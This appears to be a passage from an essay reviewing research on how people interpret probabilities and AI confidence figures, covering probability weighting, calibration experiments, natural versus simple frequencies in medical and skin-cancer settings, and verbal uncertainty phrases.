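w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

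Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the decision, and g sets how strongly the curve bends. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.61 for gambles in which people could win money.

Take p = 0.9. Raising 0.9 to the power 0.61 gives about 0.938, and raising 0.1 to the same power gives 0.245. Their sum is 1.183, which becomes 1.318 when raised to the power 1/0.61. The weight of 90% is therefore 0.938 / 1.318, or 0.71, and the weight of 10% is 0.245 / 1.318, or 0.19. Other values follow in the same way:

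| Stated probability | Weight when g = 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.19 |
| 28% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 72% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.91 |

On the curve, the weight people give a probability equals the probability itself at about 34%. The curve is steep at the ends and flatter in the middle, so a rise from 99% to 100% adds 9 points of weight, while a rise from 50% to 72% adds only 13.

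Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022), in *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, worked out how probability weighting affects people's use of software suggestions. Suppose a correct suggestion saves ten seconds of work. If suggestions are right 90% of the time, each saves nine seconds on average, so it is worth spending eight seconds to look at one. Someone who weighs 90% as 0.71 feels that it saves only about seven seconds, and ignores it. If suggestions are right 10% of the time, each saves one second on average, so it isn't worth spending a second and a half to look at one. Someone who weighs 10% as 0.19 feels that it saves about two seconds, and looks anyway. People would therefore be expected to underuse accurate suggestions and overuse inaccurate ones. Cockburn and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that its users had done so.

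The formula also implies that wording could change decisions even when people read the probability correctly. "Correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%" describe the same system, but with g at 0.61, the weights of a probability and its complement don't add up to one. The weight of 80% is 0.61, while the weight of 20% is 0.26, which leaves 0.74 for being correct. Someone who weighs whichever number is shown could therefore treat the system as 61% reliable under the first wording and 74% reliable under the second. However, the second wording might also draw attention to errors and make people more wary of the system.

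It is still unclear whether a curve like this reflects what people want or how they cope with a hard problem. Economists have often treated it as a preference. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, attribute more of it to the difficulty of the problem. They asked people how unsure they were about which choice was best for them. The less sure people were, the less their decisions varied with the probabilities and the closer those decisions were to a middle option. Making the problem more complex had the same effect.

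On that account, a doctor who treats 90% as 70% may accept the number and have no special fear of risk. She may just not know how to act on a 90% chance, and so settle for something in between. Treating 90% as 70% would then be a mistake that she might want help with.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

A gambler can trust the stated odds, but the user of a classifier often can't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice. They asked 126 people to say which city a photograph showed, out of three choices. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage for its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Only its average confidence differed between the groups:

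| Average confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy over their first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Raising or lowering the displayed confidence by ten points changed adoption by 13 to 17 points and removed about 40% of the benefit. Most people took the number at face value. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the bias in its confidence.

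In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during a practice phase whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or about right. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether the answer was correct, and saw the AI's overall results at the end. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but their final answers were no better than before.

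When people learned that an AI reporting 60% confidence was right 70% of the time, their trust in its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42. They should have adjusted the number and followed the AI more, but they still rejected too much good advice. People with an overconfident AI also lost trust, from 5.22 to 4.42, and began to reject correct suggestions. People seem to have taken a badly scaled number as a sign of a bad system, though its accuracy was still 70%.

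In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on 10 of the 20 and stated high, moderate or low confidence. On 8 puzzles its confidence matched its answer (high when right, low when wrong), on 7 this was reversed, and on the other 5 its confidence was moderate. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles after they saw the advice, but by only 2 on the reversed ones.

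The researchers also measured how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right. On their index, a score of 1 means that people made the error as often as they avoided it. Giving up a right answer scored 0.14 on the matched puzzles and 0.46 on the mismatched ones, while keeping a wrong answer scored 0.54 and 6.29. Rejecting good advice that came with low confidence was therefore by far the bigger problem.

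Fregosi and colleagues call the matched answers calibrated, but a single answer can't be calibrated in the usual sense. A calibrated program is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this study would count those errors as miscalibrated. Anyone who followed the labels did well on the matched puzzles and went wrong on the mismatched ones, so the gap mainly measures how far people follow labels. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order. The city experiment is a better guide to the harm an ordinary overconfident program does.

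He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, compared several kinds of score. Participants judged whether an AI had correctly answered a question about a picture they couldn't see, as a blind user might have to. They saw the AI's answer, its written explanation and sometimes a quality score. One score measured how many of the explanation's details another model could confirm in the picture, and another measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, showing the product of these two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

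To isolate the effect of calibration, He and colleagues then showed people four versions of the score, each described as the AI's confidence that the explanation was accurate. People did worse with scores that were less well calibrated. Calibration error explained about 60% of the variance in both users' accuracy and how often they believed wrong answers.

The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from comparing a handful of scores, not hundreds of readers. Calibration may also explain only part of the benefit. The product score, which helped people most, was also the best on average at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones, and a score can do this well or badly regardless of its calibration.

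In another test, the researchers mislabelled the scores or called them just "AI confidence", and people performed almost the same. They responded to the size of the number and apparently paid little attention to what it measured. Correcting a misreading might therefore change behaviour less than hoped.

### What people learn from feedback

People who use a system every day could in principle work out for themselves how much its confidence is worth. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 chances each to do so. A participant watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI thought was most numerous and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so only the confidence figure was any help. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the confidence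 figures followed four different patterns:

| Pattern | Best rule for the participant | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe the AI above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People coped well when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. They at first believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. They had much more trouble when the pattern was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

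Li and Steyvers modelled what participants believed. If c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, then

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + s × log[c / (1 − c)]

The number b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and s is how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and s averaged 0.69. An average participant would therefore have taken 10% confidence to mean a 29% chance of being right, 50% to mean 65%, and 90% to mean 89%. Like the gambling curve, this raises low probabilities, but it barely changes 90% because people began by trusting the AI. So people may not discount high probabilities from every AI system as they do in gambles.

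By the end, the people who failed to learn the reversed pattern were ignoring the stated confidence rather than continuing to trust it when it was high. Their s was almost exactly zero. Successful learners reached an s of about −2.2, which means they treated higher confidence as a reason to trust the prediction less. Ignoring a misleading signal is safer than following it, but it leaves the signal's information unused.

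These results look far more hopeful than those from the city photographs, where few people noticed that anything was wrong. One reason is that participants got feedback after every trial. The task was also easier than it sounds. Even the "standard" confidence was badly calibrated, since the study's settings imply that answers shown at 60% were right about 96% of the time. Participants only had to find the cut-off between right and wrong answers, and a perfect observer could have scored 97%. Noticing that an AI's 80% means 70% takes many more cases, because a system that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time are both often right and sometimes wrong.

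The doctor would have an even harder time checking the scores, because she gets biopsy results only for the moles she removes. If she never removes a mole that scores above 95% benign, she can't find out whether those scores are too high until a patient comes back with cancer.

### When readers can check the evidence

None of those participants could look up the right answer, so they had to rely on the AI's confidence or their own judgement. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a percentage showing how certain the AI was. They could also open the two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

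People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the certainty figure was high and 46.5% when it was low. Whether the verdict was right made a bigger difference. People used 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. When asked what they had based their decisions on, they mentioned the documents in 67.8% of cases and the certainty figure in 31%. Almost two thirds of people opened both documents for every claim.

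Giving the certainty figure limited weight was sensible here, both because the documents were better evidence and because taking the figure literally could mislead. One claim was that a windmill can never produce as much energy as its construction used. The AI correctly labelled it "False", with 31% certainty. A participant who read that as a 31% chance that the verdict was right would have concluded that the claim was probably true. Treating the figure as a vague warning would have avoided this mistake. The researchers had derived certainty from how spread out the model's output probabilities were, and counted anything below 50% as low.

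Participants could open the documents with one click and had up to five minutes per claim. A doctor assessing a mole has no such document, and the closest equivalent, a biopsy, takes much more effort than opening one.

### Rejecting confident accusations

High confidence usually makes people follow an AI more. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They showed 373 people written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, along with a supposed lie detector's verdict on a slider from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). Participants gave their own verdicts on an identical slider and were told that the detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

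When the detector classified an account as a lie, participants' verdicts were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the detector's, but when it classified an account as true, theirs were only 5.3 points closer to "lie". The gap between participants' verdicts and the detector's widened as the detector's confidence rose, especially when it classified an account as a lie. Participants moved away from both detectors' verdicts, but were less likely to do so with the 89% detector.

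"Reject" is a strong word for this, because the detector's accusations averaged about 25 points on the "lie" side, and a shift of 19.4 points leaves the average participant still leaning slightly towards "lie". Part of the effect of the detector's confidence is also automatic, since someone who ignores the detector and always answers near the middle will be further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. But when the researchers looked only at the size of the gaps, confidence made a difference for accusations and not for verdicts of "true", which suggests a real reluctance to accuse.

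This caution reduced accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a true account would score higher than a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The 89% detector scored 0.90 alone, but people using it scored 0.76. People using the 54% detector scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from its verdicts more.

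Participants would have done better to copy the accurate detector, but that alone doesn't make them irrational. In ordinary life, most people tell the truth most of the time, and a false accusation can do serious harm. Suppose a detector tuned to an equal mix of truths and lies gives an account a 90% probability of being a lie. If only one account in ten is a lie, that probability falls to 50%. Half the accounts in this experiment were lies, but participants were told only that the accounts came from a collection containing both truths and lies. Telling them the true share would have helped show whether they discounted the accusations because they thought lies were rare or because they disliked calling someone a liar. The first group would then have no reason to discount the accusations, whereas the second would probably continue to do so.

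## What frequency displays improve and what they do not

Combining a lie detector's verdict with the share of accounts that are lies requires Bayes' rule or something equivalent. People find this easier with counts than with percentages, and many psychologists recommend counts for communicating risk in general. That advice conflates two formats. Natural frequencies are several counts from one population, which a reader combines to work out a conditional probability. A simple frequency is one probability rewritten as a count, so "72% benign" becomes "72 out of 100 moles with this score are benign". The evidence for natural frequencies is much stronger, but a screen that shows a single predicted probability can usually offer only a simple frequency.

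### The mammogram problem

Suppose that 1% of the women who attend breast screening have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women with cancer and for 10% of the women without it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The calculation is much easier with counts. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 90 of them test positive. So do 990 of the 9,900 women without cancer. Of the 1,080 women who test positive, 90, or about 8%, have cancer.

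With the counts, a reader only needs to divide 90 by the sum of 90 and 990. The counts already reflect the base rate, because there are so many healthy women that even a 10% error rate produces 990 false alarms. Someone who has the percentages must multiply by the base rate, and may well answer 90% if they skip that step.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared the two formats in 1995, using slightly different figures. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces their counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 had the disease. Eight of those 10 tested positive, and so did 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 people who tested positive had the disease, again about 8%.

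Counts help in this way only if they come from the same population. The statement "90 out of 100 women with cancer test positive, and 10 out of 100 women without cancer do" uses counts, but it makes both groups the same size, so the reader can't see that cancer is rare. The figure "5 out of 100 healthy bushes", from the test of machine-learning students, has the same weakness. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve the term "natural frequencies" for counts from a single pool of patients in problems that call for Bayes' rule. They say this helps make sense of findings that otherwise seem contradictory.

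McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of this research in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the version published in 2017, 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. That is a large improvement, but about three quarters still got the wrong answer. Weber and colleagues attribute some of the failures to "frequency phobia", a reluctance to calculate with the counts.

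Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students a questionnaire and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

Psychologists disagree about why the format works. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer describe two accounts in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*. The first is that people evolved to process natural frequencies automatically. The second is that counts help people see how one group sits inside another, such as the women with cancer among all those who test positive, and people then reason their way to the answer. Chapman and Liu's result fits the second account better, since an automatic skill shouldn't depend much on being good at mathematics. Neither account gives much reason to expect a benefit from rewriting a single 72% as "72 out of 100", because the reader has nothing to work out.

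### Natural frequencies for a classifier

Users of a classifier face the mammogram problem when they know how often the program flags cancers and harmless lesions but want to know how likely a flagged lesion is to be cancer. The program that won the skin-lesion competition flagged about 274 cancers and 13,500 harmless lesions. A doctor who sees these counts is less likely to mistake the program's 80% detection rate for the chance that a flagged lesion is cancer.

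Readers of a calibrated predicted probability don't need to do this calculation unless the program is used somewhere with a different base rate. Suppose the program scores 1,000 moles from the clinic where 20% are malignant, and gives a score of 28% malignant to 14 of the 200 malignant moles and 36 of the 800 benign ones. Then 14 of the 50 moles with that score, or 28%, are malignant, so the score is calibrated.

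In whole-body screening, where one lesion in 1,084 is malignant, 108,400 lesions would include 100 cancers. If malignant and benign lesions get this score at the same rates as before, 7 of the cancers and about 4,870 of the benign lesions will have it. About one in 700 lesions with the score would then be malignant, which matches the earlier calculation with odds. A careful reader could work this out from the clinic's four counts. Displaying "28 out of 100 moles with this score are malignant" would be as wrong in whole-body screening as displaying "28%".

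Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) point out in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that in most early experiments, people used one yes-or-no clue to decide between two possibilities. The researchers found that natural frequencies also help with more complex problems, which is encouraging for classifiers, whose scores can take many values.

### Restating a single probability

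A simple frequency can help by naming the reference class, as in "72 out of 100 moles with this score are benign". It can also make the failures more vivid, because 28 people with cancer are easier to picture than 28%. It doesn't make calculation easier, because "72 out of 100" and "72%" are the same number.

A percentage can name the reference class as well as a frequency can. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't say who the 10% are. It recommends either "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" or "10% of those with pre-diabetes", along with a time period. The psychiatrist who began telling patients about "three to five out of every ten people" changed the format and named the people at the same time, so the story can't show which change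 cleared up the misunderstanding. A doctor who reads "72 out of 100", with no mention of moles or scores, learns no more than one who reads "72%".

Ancker and colleagues reviewed experiments published up to 2020 on presenting health numbers to patients and other laypeople. The second part of their review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), covers 466 findings from 161 articles. They rate the evidence as strong that people perceive a risk as equally large whether they read a percentage ("10%") or a rate ("10 in 100"). Five of the six relevant comparisons showed no significant difference. In the sixth, people perceived a lower risk from the rates, but the rates were in running text and the percentages in a table, so the layout could have caused the difference.

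Results on finding and remembering numbers are mixed. The first part of the review describes one highly credible experiment in which people were better at finding percentages in a table of drug facts than rates such as "number per 1,000". Of three less credible experiments, one found no difference, one found slightly better recall with rates, and one favoured percentages. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a randomised trial in which 245 people read summaries of medical research. Having to convert between percentages and frequencies made no significant difference to how well they understood the findings.

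*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 2021 study published after the review's cut-off date, conflicts with the review on how large risks feel. People judged a risk to be 11 percentage points higher when they read it as "x in 100" than when they read it as a percentage, and 13 points higher when they read it as "x in 1000". The study used risks between 0.01% and 20%, so it provides little evidence about how people read a prediction of "72% benign". It is more relevant to the chance of cancer in a mole that the program labels safe, since "5 out of 100" might worry a patient more than "5%".

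Researchers in the two-part review measured how large a risk seemed, whether people could recall or compare the numbers, and what people intended to do. They did not measure whether readers knew what a percentage was a percentage of. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that counts are inherently better than percentages, but a count with a clearly named reference class might still prevent the misreading that occurs with rain forecasts.

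### Denominator neglect and "1 in X"

Counts can also mislead. *Beyond Fracture Probability* defines denominator neglect as the tendency to focus on the first number in a ratio and ignore the second. It can make "10 out of 100" seem more likely than "1 out of 10". Many people judge small risks this way, but Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012), in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, found in four experiments that the usual test exaggerates the effect. The test's wording leads people to misunderstand the task's aim and overlook that the two ratios are equal.

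*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* describes seven experiments in which "1 in 200" seemed bigger and more alarming than "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. If people always ignored the second number, "1 in 200" would seem smaller. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this "1-in-X" effect as strong, with 16 findings in favour and 6 that didn't detect it. It is one of only three presentation effects for which they found at least moderate evidence of a change in health behaviour or intentions. In the COVID-19 study, "1 in x" raised the perceived risk by 30 percentage points compared with a percentage.

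Nobody has a good explanation for this effect. In a series of studies summarised on a conference poster, Savadori (2025) tested whether it arises because "1 in 50" makes people picture one unlucky person and feel for them. Empathy did not account for the effect, and neither did the personal relevance of the disease or how easily people could think of examples.

A designer can avoid the effect by keeping the denominator the same. With "1 in 4" for one mole and "1 in 7" for another, the larger number belongs to the smaller risk. The risks are easier to compare as "25 out of 100" and "14 out of 100". In the first part of their review, Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match.

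Making failures vivid may help some readers and mislead others. A doctor who treats "72% benign" as "benign" might benefit from reading that 28 of 100 such moles are cancers. But people choosing between gambles tend to underweight a 72% chance, and a doctor who does the same might make worse decisions if the display drew attention to the 28. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure whether decisions improve, not only whether people become more cautious.

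### A program that is right "5 out of 10 times"

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested stating a program's accuracy as a simple frequency. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with 80 people in each condition and 20 reviews per person. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. Those who also saw the program's verdict were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told, correctly, that the program was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time.

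The researchers then gave other groups false accuracy figures. People who were told that the program was about 50% accurate still followed its verdicts more often than people who were given no figure. When there are only two possible answers, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, so a reader who understood and believed the figure would have ignored the program.

Another group read the same sentence with the added words "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". These people followed the program about 10% less often than those who saw only "50%", and about as often as those who saw no accuracy figure. The added words seem to have helped them understand how poor the stated accuracy was.

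It also made them less accurate, by about 7%, because the program was actually right 87% of the time. This loss is consistent with people departing from the program in an extra 10% of cases, if both figures are percentage points. In a two-way choice, each departure replaces an 87% chance of being right with a 13% chance, so departing in an extra 10% of cases lowers accuracy by about 7.4 points. People responded sensibly to a false statement, so the frequency format was not at fault. But a display that makes a number more persuasive also increases the harm when the number is wrong, and neural networks often report badly calibrated confidence.

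The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count, because the longer sentence also repeated the figure and explained that accuracy means being correct. The study could have separated these effects by having another group read "which means that it is correct half the time". Lai and Tan's result also concerns the program's overall accuracy, and people might react differently to the confidence for a single case, which varies between cases.

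### Frequencies in skin cancer screening

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested frequencies for single predictions in a task very like the mole example. The 50 participants were mostly young and well educated, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each looked at 15 pictures, 3 of which showed melanomas. For each picture, they decided whether it showed cancer, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15.

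One group saw the AI's verdict with no confidence figure. Another also saw the AI's raw confidence (such as "AI Confidence: 82"), and a third saw the calibrated figure instead ("AI Confidence: 72"). The last group saw the verdict with a sentence saying that, of 100 similar samples, "AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 out of the 72" would turn out to be benign.

People's first answers were right 53% of the time, and their final answers 67%. They almost never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, so Cao and colleagues focused on the 375 answers where it disagreed. People switched to the AI's answer in 200 of those. In the frequency group, they switched more often when the AI was more confident, and the relation was strong (p < 0.001). The two groups that saw a confidence figure without a frequency showed no sign of this relation.

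This is the best evidence that a frequency can help people use a classifier's confidence, but the analysis has two weaknesses. The researchers treated every answer as independent, although the frequency group's 103 answers came from about 13 people, so a few who paid close attention to the confidence could have produced much of the result. The researchers also fitted a separate regression for each group and report no direct test of whether the relation was stronger in the frequency group than in the others. A significant result in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The contrast is sharp enough that a direct test might well confirm it, but the test would have to allow for repeated answers from the same people.

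A later analysis in the same paper does make that allowance. With all displays pooled, the odds that people switched rose about 5% for each extra point of AI confidence. The final model has no term for whether this relation varied by display, so it can't support the claim about frequencies. Only the calibrated percentage significantly raised switching overall compared with showing no confidence figure.

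The frequency did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong and the person had first answered correctly, the person switched to the wrong answer in these shares of cases:

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences are not significant, but with so few cases the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Following the AI's confidence closely might not have helped much anyway, because its three wrong verdicts had raw confidence of 94, 82 and 64. A person who relied on the number had good reason to switch to the wrong verdict when it was 94.

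The frequency display looks slightly better when judged by people's confidence in their own answers. When they and the AI had made the same mistake, their confidence rose by 13.3 points with no AI confidence on the screen and by 10.3 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. When the AI had disagreed and their final answer was right, their confidence fell by 12.7 points with the calibrated percentage. It rose by 1.4 both with the frequency and with no AI confidence shown, so in those cases the frequency only avoided a drawback of the percentage. These comparisons also treat each answer as if it came from a different person.

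The frequency group did not feel better informed about the AI's confidence. They rated their understanding at 3.54 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the group shown calibrated percentages and 3.31 for the group shown raw percentages, and these differences were not significant. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) with a similarly mixed result. Showing confidence in frequency format helped people adjust their trust in an AI but did not make their decisions more accurate.

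### The problem with "51 out of the 72"

The sentence that the frequency group read describes a program unlike most classifiers. Cao and colleagues derive it in an appendix, from a table of what would happen to a number of cases that all receive the same score. For a calibrated score of 72% benign, the table assumes that the program labels 72 of 100 such moles benign and 28 malignant, and that the labels have nothing to do with which moles are benign. Of the 72 moles labelled benign, 72%, or about 52, then really are. (The display says 51, presumably because of rounding.)

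This would be right if the program chose each label at random, with a 72% chance of choosing "benign". A classifier with a threshold gives the same label to every mole with the same score. If the threshold is 0.5, it labels all 100 moles benign and is right about 72 of them:

| Outcome for 100 moles that score 72% benign | Labels drawn at random, as in the appendix | Labels set by a threshold |
|---|---|---|
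| Labelled benign, and benign | 52 | 72 |
| Labelled benign, but malignant | 20 | 28 |
| Labelled malignant, but benign | 20 | 0 |
| Labelled malignant, and malignant | 8 | 0 |
| Correct labels | 60 | 72 |

Cao and colleagues don't discuss this difference, which can be inferred by comparing their table with how a threshold works. They say they used a stand-in for the actual frequencies because their model was not perfectly calibrated.

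A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets about 71%, which is close to the right answer, but one who remembers "51 out of 100" will think the AI is barely better than a coin toss. The sentence is also hard to follow, which may be why people who read it didn't feel they understood the AI's confidence better.

The calculation may also have contributed to the main result. The last count in the sentence comes from squaring the probability, so it varies more from case to case than the probability does. Calibrated confidence levels of 60% and 95% differ by 35 points, while the corresponding counts in the frequency display, 36 and 90, differ by 54. People in the frequency group therefore saw a bigger contrast between the AI's low-confidence and high-confidence verdicts, and this alone could have made them respond more strongly.

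A correct simple frequency would be "Of 100 moles with this score, 72 are benign and 28 are malignant". Nobody in the experiment saw that sentence, so the study can't show whether it would work better or worse than "AI Confidence: 72".

### Preferring a frequency and acting on it

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) used a clearer frequency. In the study, 86 crowd workers read about four imaginary residents of a retirement village and guessed whether each was at risk of heart disease. They then saw an AI's prediction with a short explanation and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. Finally, they saw how confident the AI was and rated the prediction again.

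One group of 29 read only a percentage, such as "the AI is 90% confident". A second group of 28 also read the basis for the percentage, which was that among 200 residents of the same age, blood pressure and level of triglycerides (a type of fat in the blood), the AI had correctly predicted that 180 were at risk. The second explanation describes the reference class by features that a reader can recognise, unlike "100 samples like this".

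The extra information made no significant difference to acceptance. On average, ratings rose by 0.15 points after the percentage and by 0.10 after the frequency. Both groups paid attention to how confident the AI was:

| Display | Change in acceptance at 90% confidence | Change in acceptance at 65% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage only | +0.43 | −0.14 |
| Percentage and frequency | +0.57 | −0.38 |

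The gap between high and low confidence is wider with the frequency, but the groups are so small that this could be chance. The first row also suggests that people can use a plain percentage, although participants in the skin cancer experiment seemed to ignore the percentages they saw. The tasks differed in many ways, including that Zukerman and Maruf's participants first saw the prediction without a stated confidence, so the number was the only new information when they rated the prediction again.

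A third group of 29 people saw both displays for every resident and strongly preferred the frequency. Asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the frequency in 90 of 116 responses and the percentage in 10. The results were similar for completeness, relevance and understanding the AI's reasoning. People who saw only one display gave similar ratings whichever one they saw, and none of the differences was significant.

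The third group always saw the percentage first, and the frequency version then repeated it and added more information, so readers who judged the longer text more complete were right. Zukerman and Maruf acknowledge that length can affect such judgements, but they didn't pad the percentage version because that would have changed it in other ways. The preference is good evidence that people want to know where a confidence figure comes from, but weak evidence that they want a count instead of a percentage, since the text they preferred contained both.

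### Real counts and round ones

Zukerman and Maruf also varied how many residents the frequency referred to. In the second group, acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the AI's record covered 200 similar residents and fell by 0.23 when it covered 20. People who respond this way are using information that a percentage leaves out, since 18 right out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 180 out of 200.

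The effect is less certain than it looks because the researchers used only four of the eight possible combinations of prediction, confidence and group size, to avoid tiring participants. The larger group appeared only with high-confidence predictions that a resident was at risk and low-confidence predictions that a resident was not. The smaller group appeared only with the other two combinations. If people respond more strongly to confidence when the news is bad, this design would make that difference look like an effect of group size. Among participants who saw both displays, group size made no significant difference overall.

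Even so, a simple frequency with a round denominator doesn't show how many cases it is based on. If engineers tested the mole program's 72% score on only 25 moles, "72 out of 100" may mislead a reader into thinking that somebody checked 100, whereas "18 out of 25" would not. But actual counts have different denominators, which makes two moles harder to compare. A display could give both the count and the percentage, as Zukerman and Maruf's did with "180 (90%)".

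None of these experiments separates the effect of a count from the effect of the words around it. Researchers could do so by showing four groups of doctors the same predictions, each group in a different form: "72% benign", "72 out of 100 benign", "72% of moles with this score are benign" and "72 out of 100 moles with this score are benign". They could ask the doctors what the number refers to and record how often they follow good and bad advice. If the last two groups did equally well, and better than the first two, a hospital could keep its percentages and just name the reference class.

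## Words, pictures, prediction sets and training

Naming the reference class, as in "72% of moles with this score are benign", doesn't prevent every misreading. A doctor can still read this as simply "benign", and a patient can still take the other 28% as a measure of how bad her cancer is. Designers have tried replacing the percentage with words or pictures, listing several possible answers, marking the doubtful parts of an answer, and teaching users about the system beforehand. Each approach can prevent one misreading and cause another.

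### Words instead of percentages

Readers are unlikely to mistake "probably benign" for the program's overall accuracy, and the phrase doesn't look more exact than it is. Some patients struggle with numbers. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes an online tool that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. In one example, it showed "35.04%", a note that this means about 35 out of 100 couples, and a graph. Of the 37 patients who sent feedback, 24% said they did not understand their results.

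The patients most often asked whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic the tool hadn't asked about. They wanted to know who the 100 couples were, and they couldn't learn that from "fairly unlikely" any more than from "35%".

The main problem with words is that readers disagree about how large a chance a given phrase expresses. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that the same phrase means different things to different people and in different contexts. A doctor may write "probably benign" for a 72% chance, and her patient may read it as 95%.

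A word can also mislead if the designer derives it from the wrong number. Sivaprasad and Reiter discuss a simple model of heart disease that was right for 92% of test patients. Two patients can both get the prediction "low risk", although one prediction is based on 1,519 earlier patients and the other on 19. Sivaprasad and Reiter reasonably want wording that conveys this difference, but they measure confidence with a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real pattern, and treat a p-value of 0 as 100% confidence. With 1,519 patients, the p-value can be close to 0 even if a fair number of them later developed heart disease. "Very confident" would then mislead even a reader who understood the phrase.

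Showing both a word and a number doesn't avoid the difficulty, because people respond to both. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people decided whether to turn off a circuit after seeing a numerical forecast of the risk and the forecaster's confidence in it. When the risk was 25%, they were generally more likely to turn the circuit off if confidence was low than if it was high, but at 50% and 75% they were less likely to. Low confidence moved decisions towards the middle, which is appropriate if the number left out some of the forecaster's doubt, but if the number already included that doubt, people counted it twice.

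### What language models know and what users think they know

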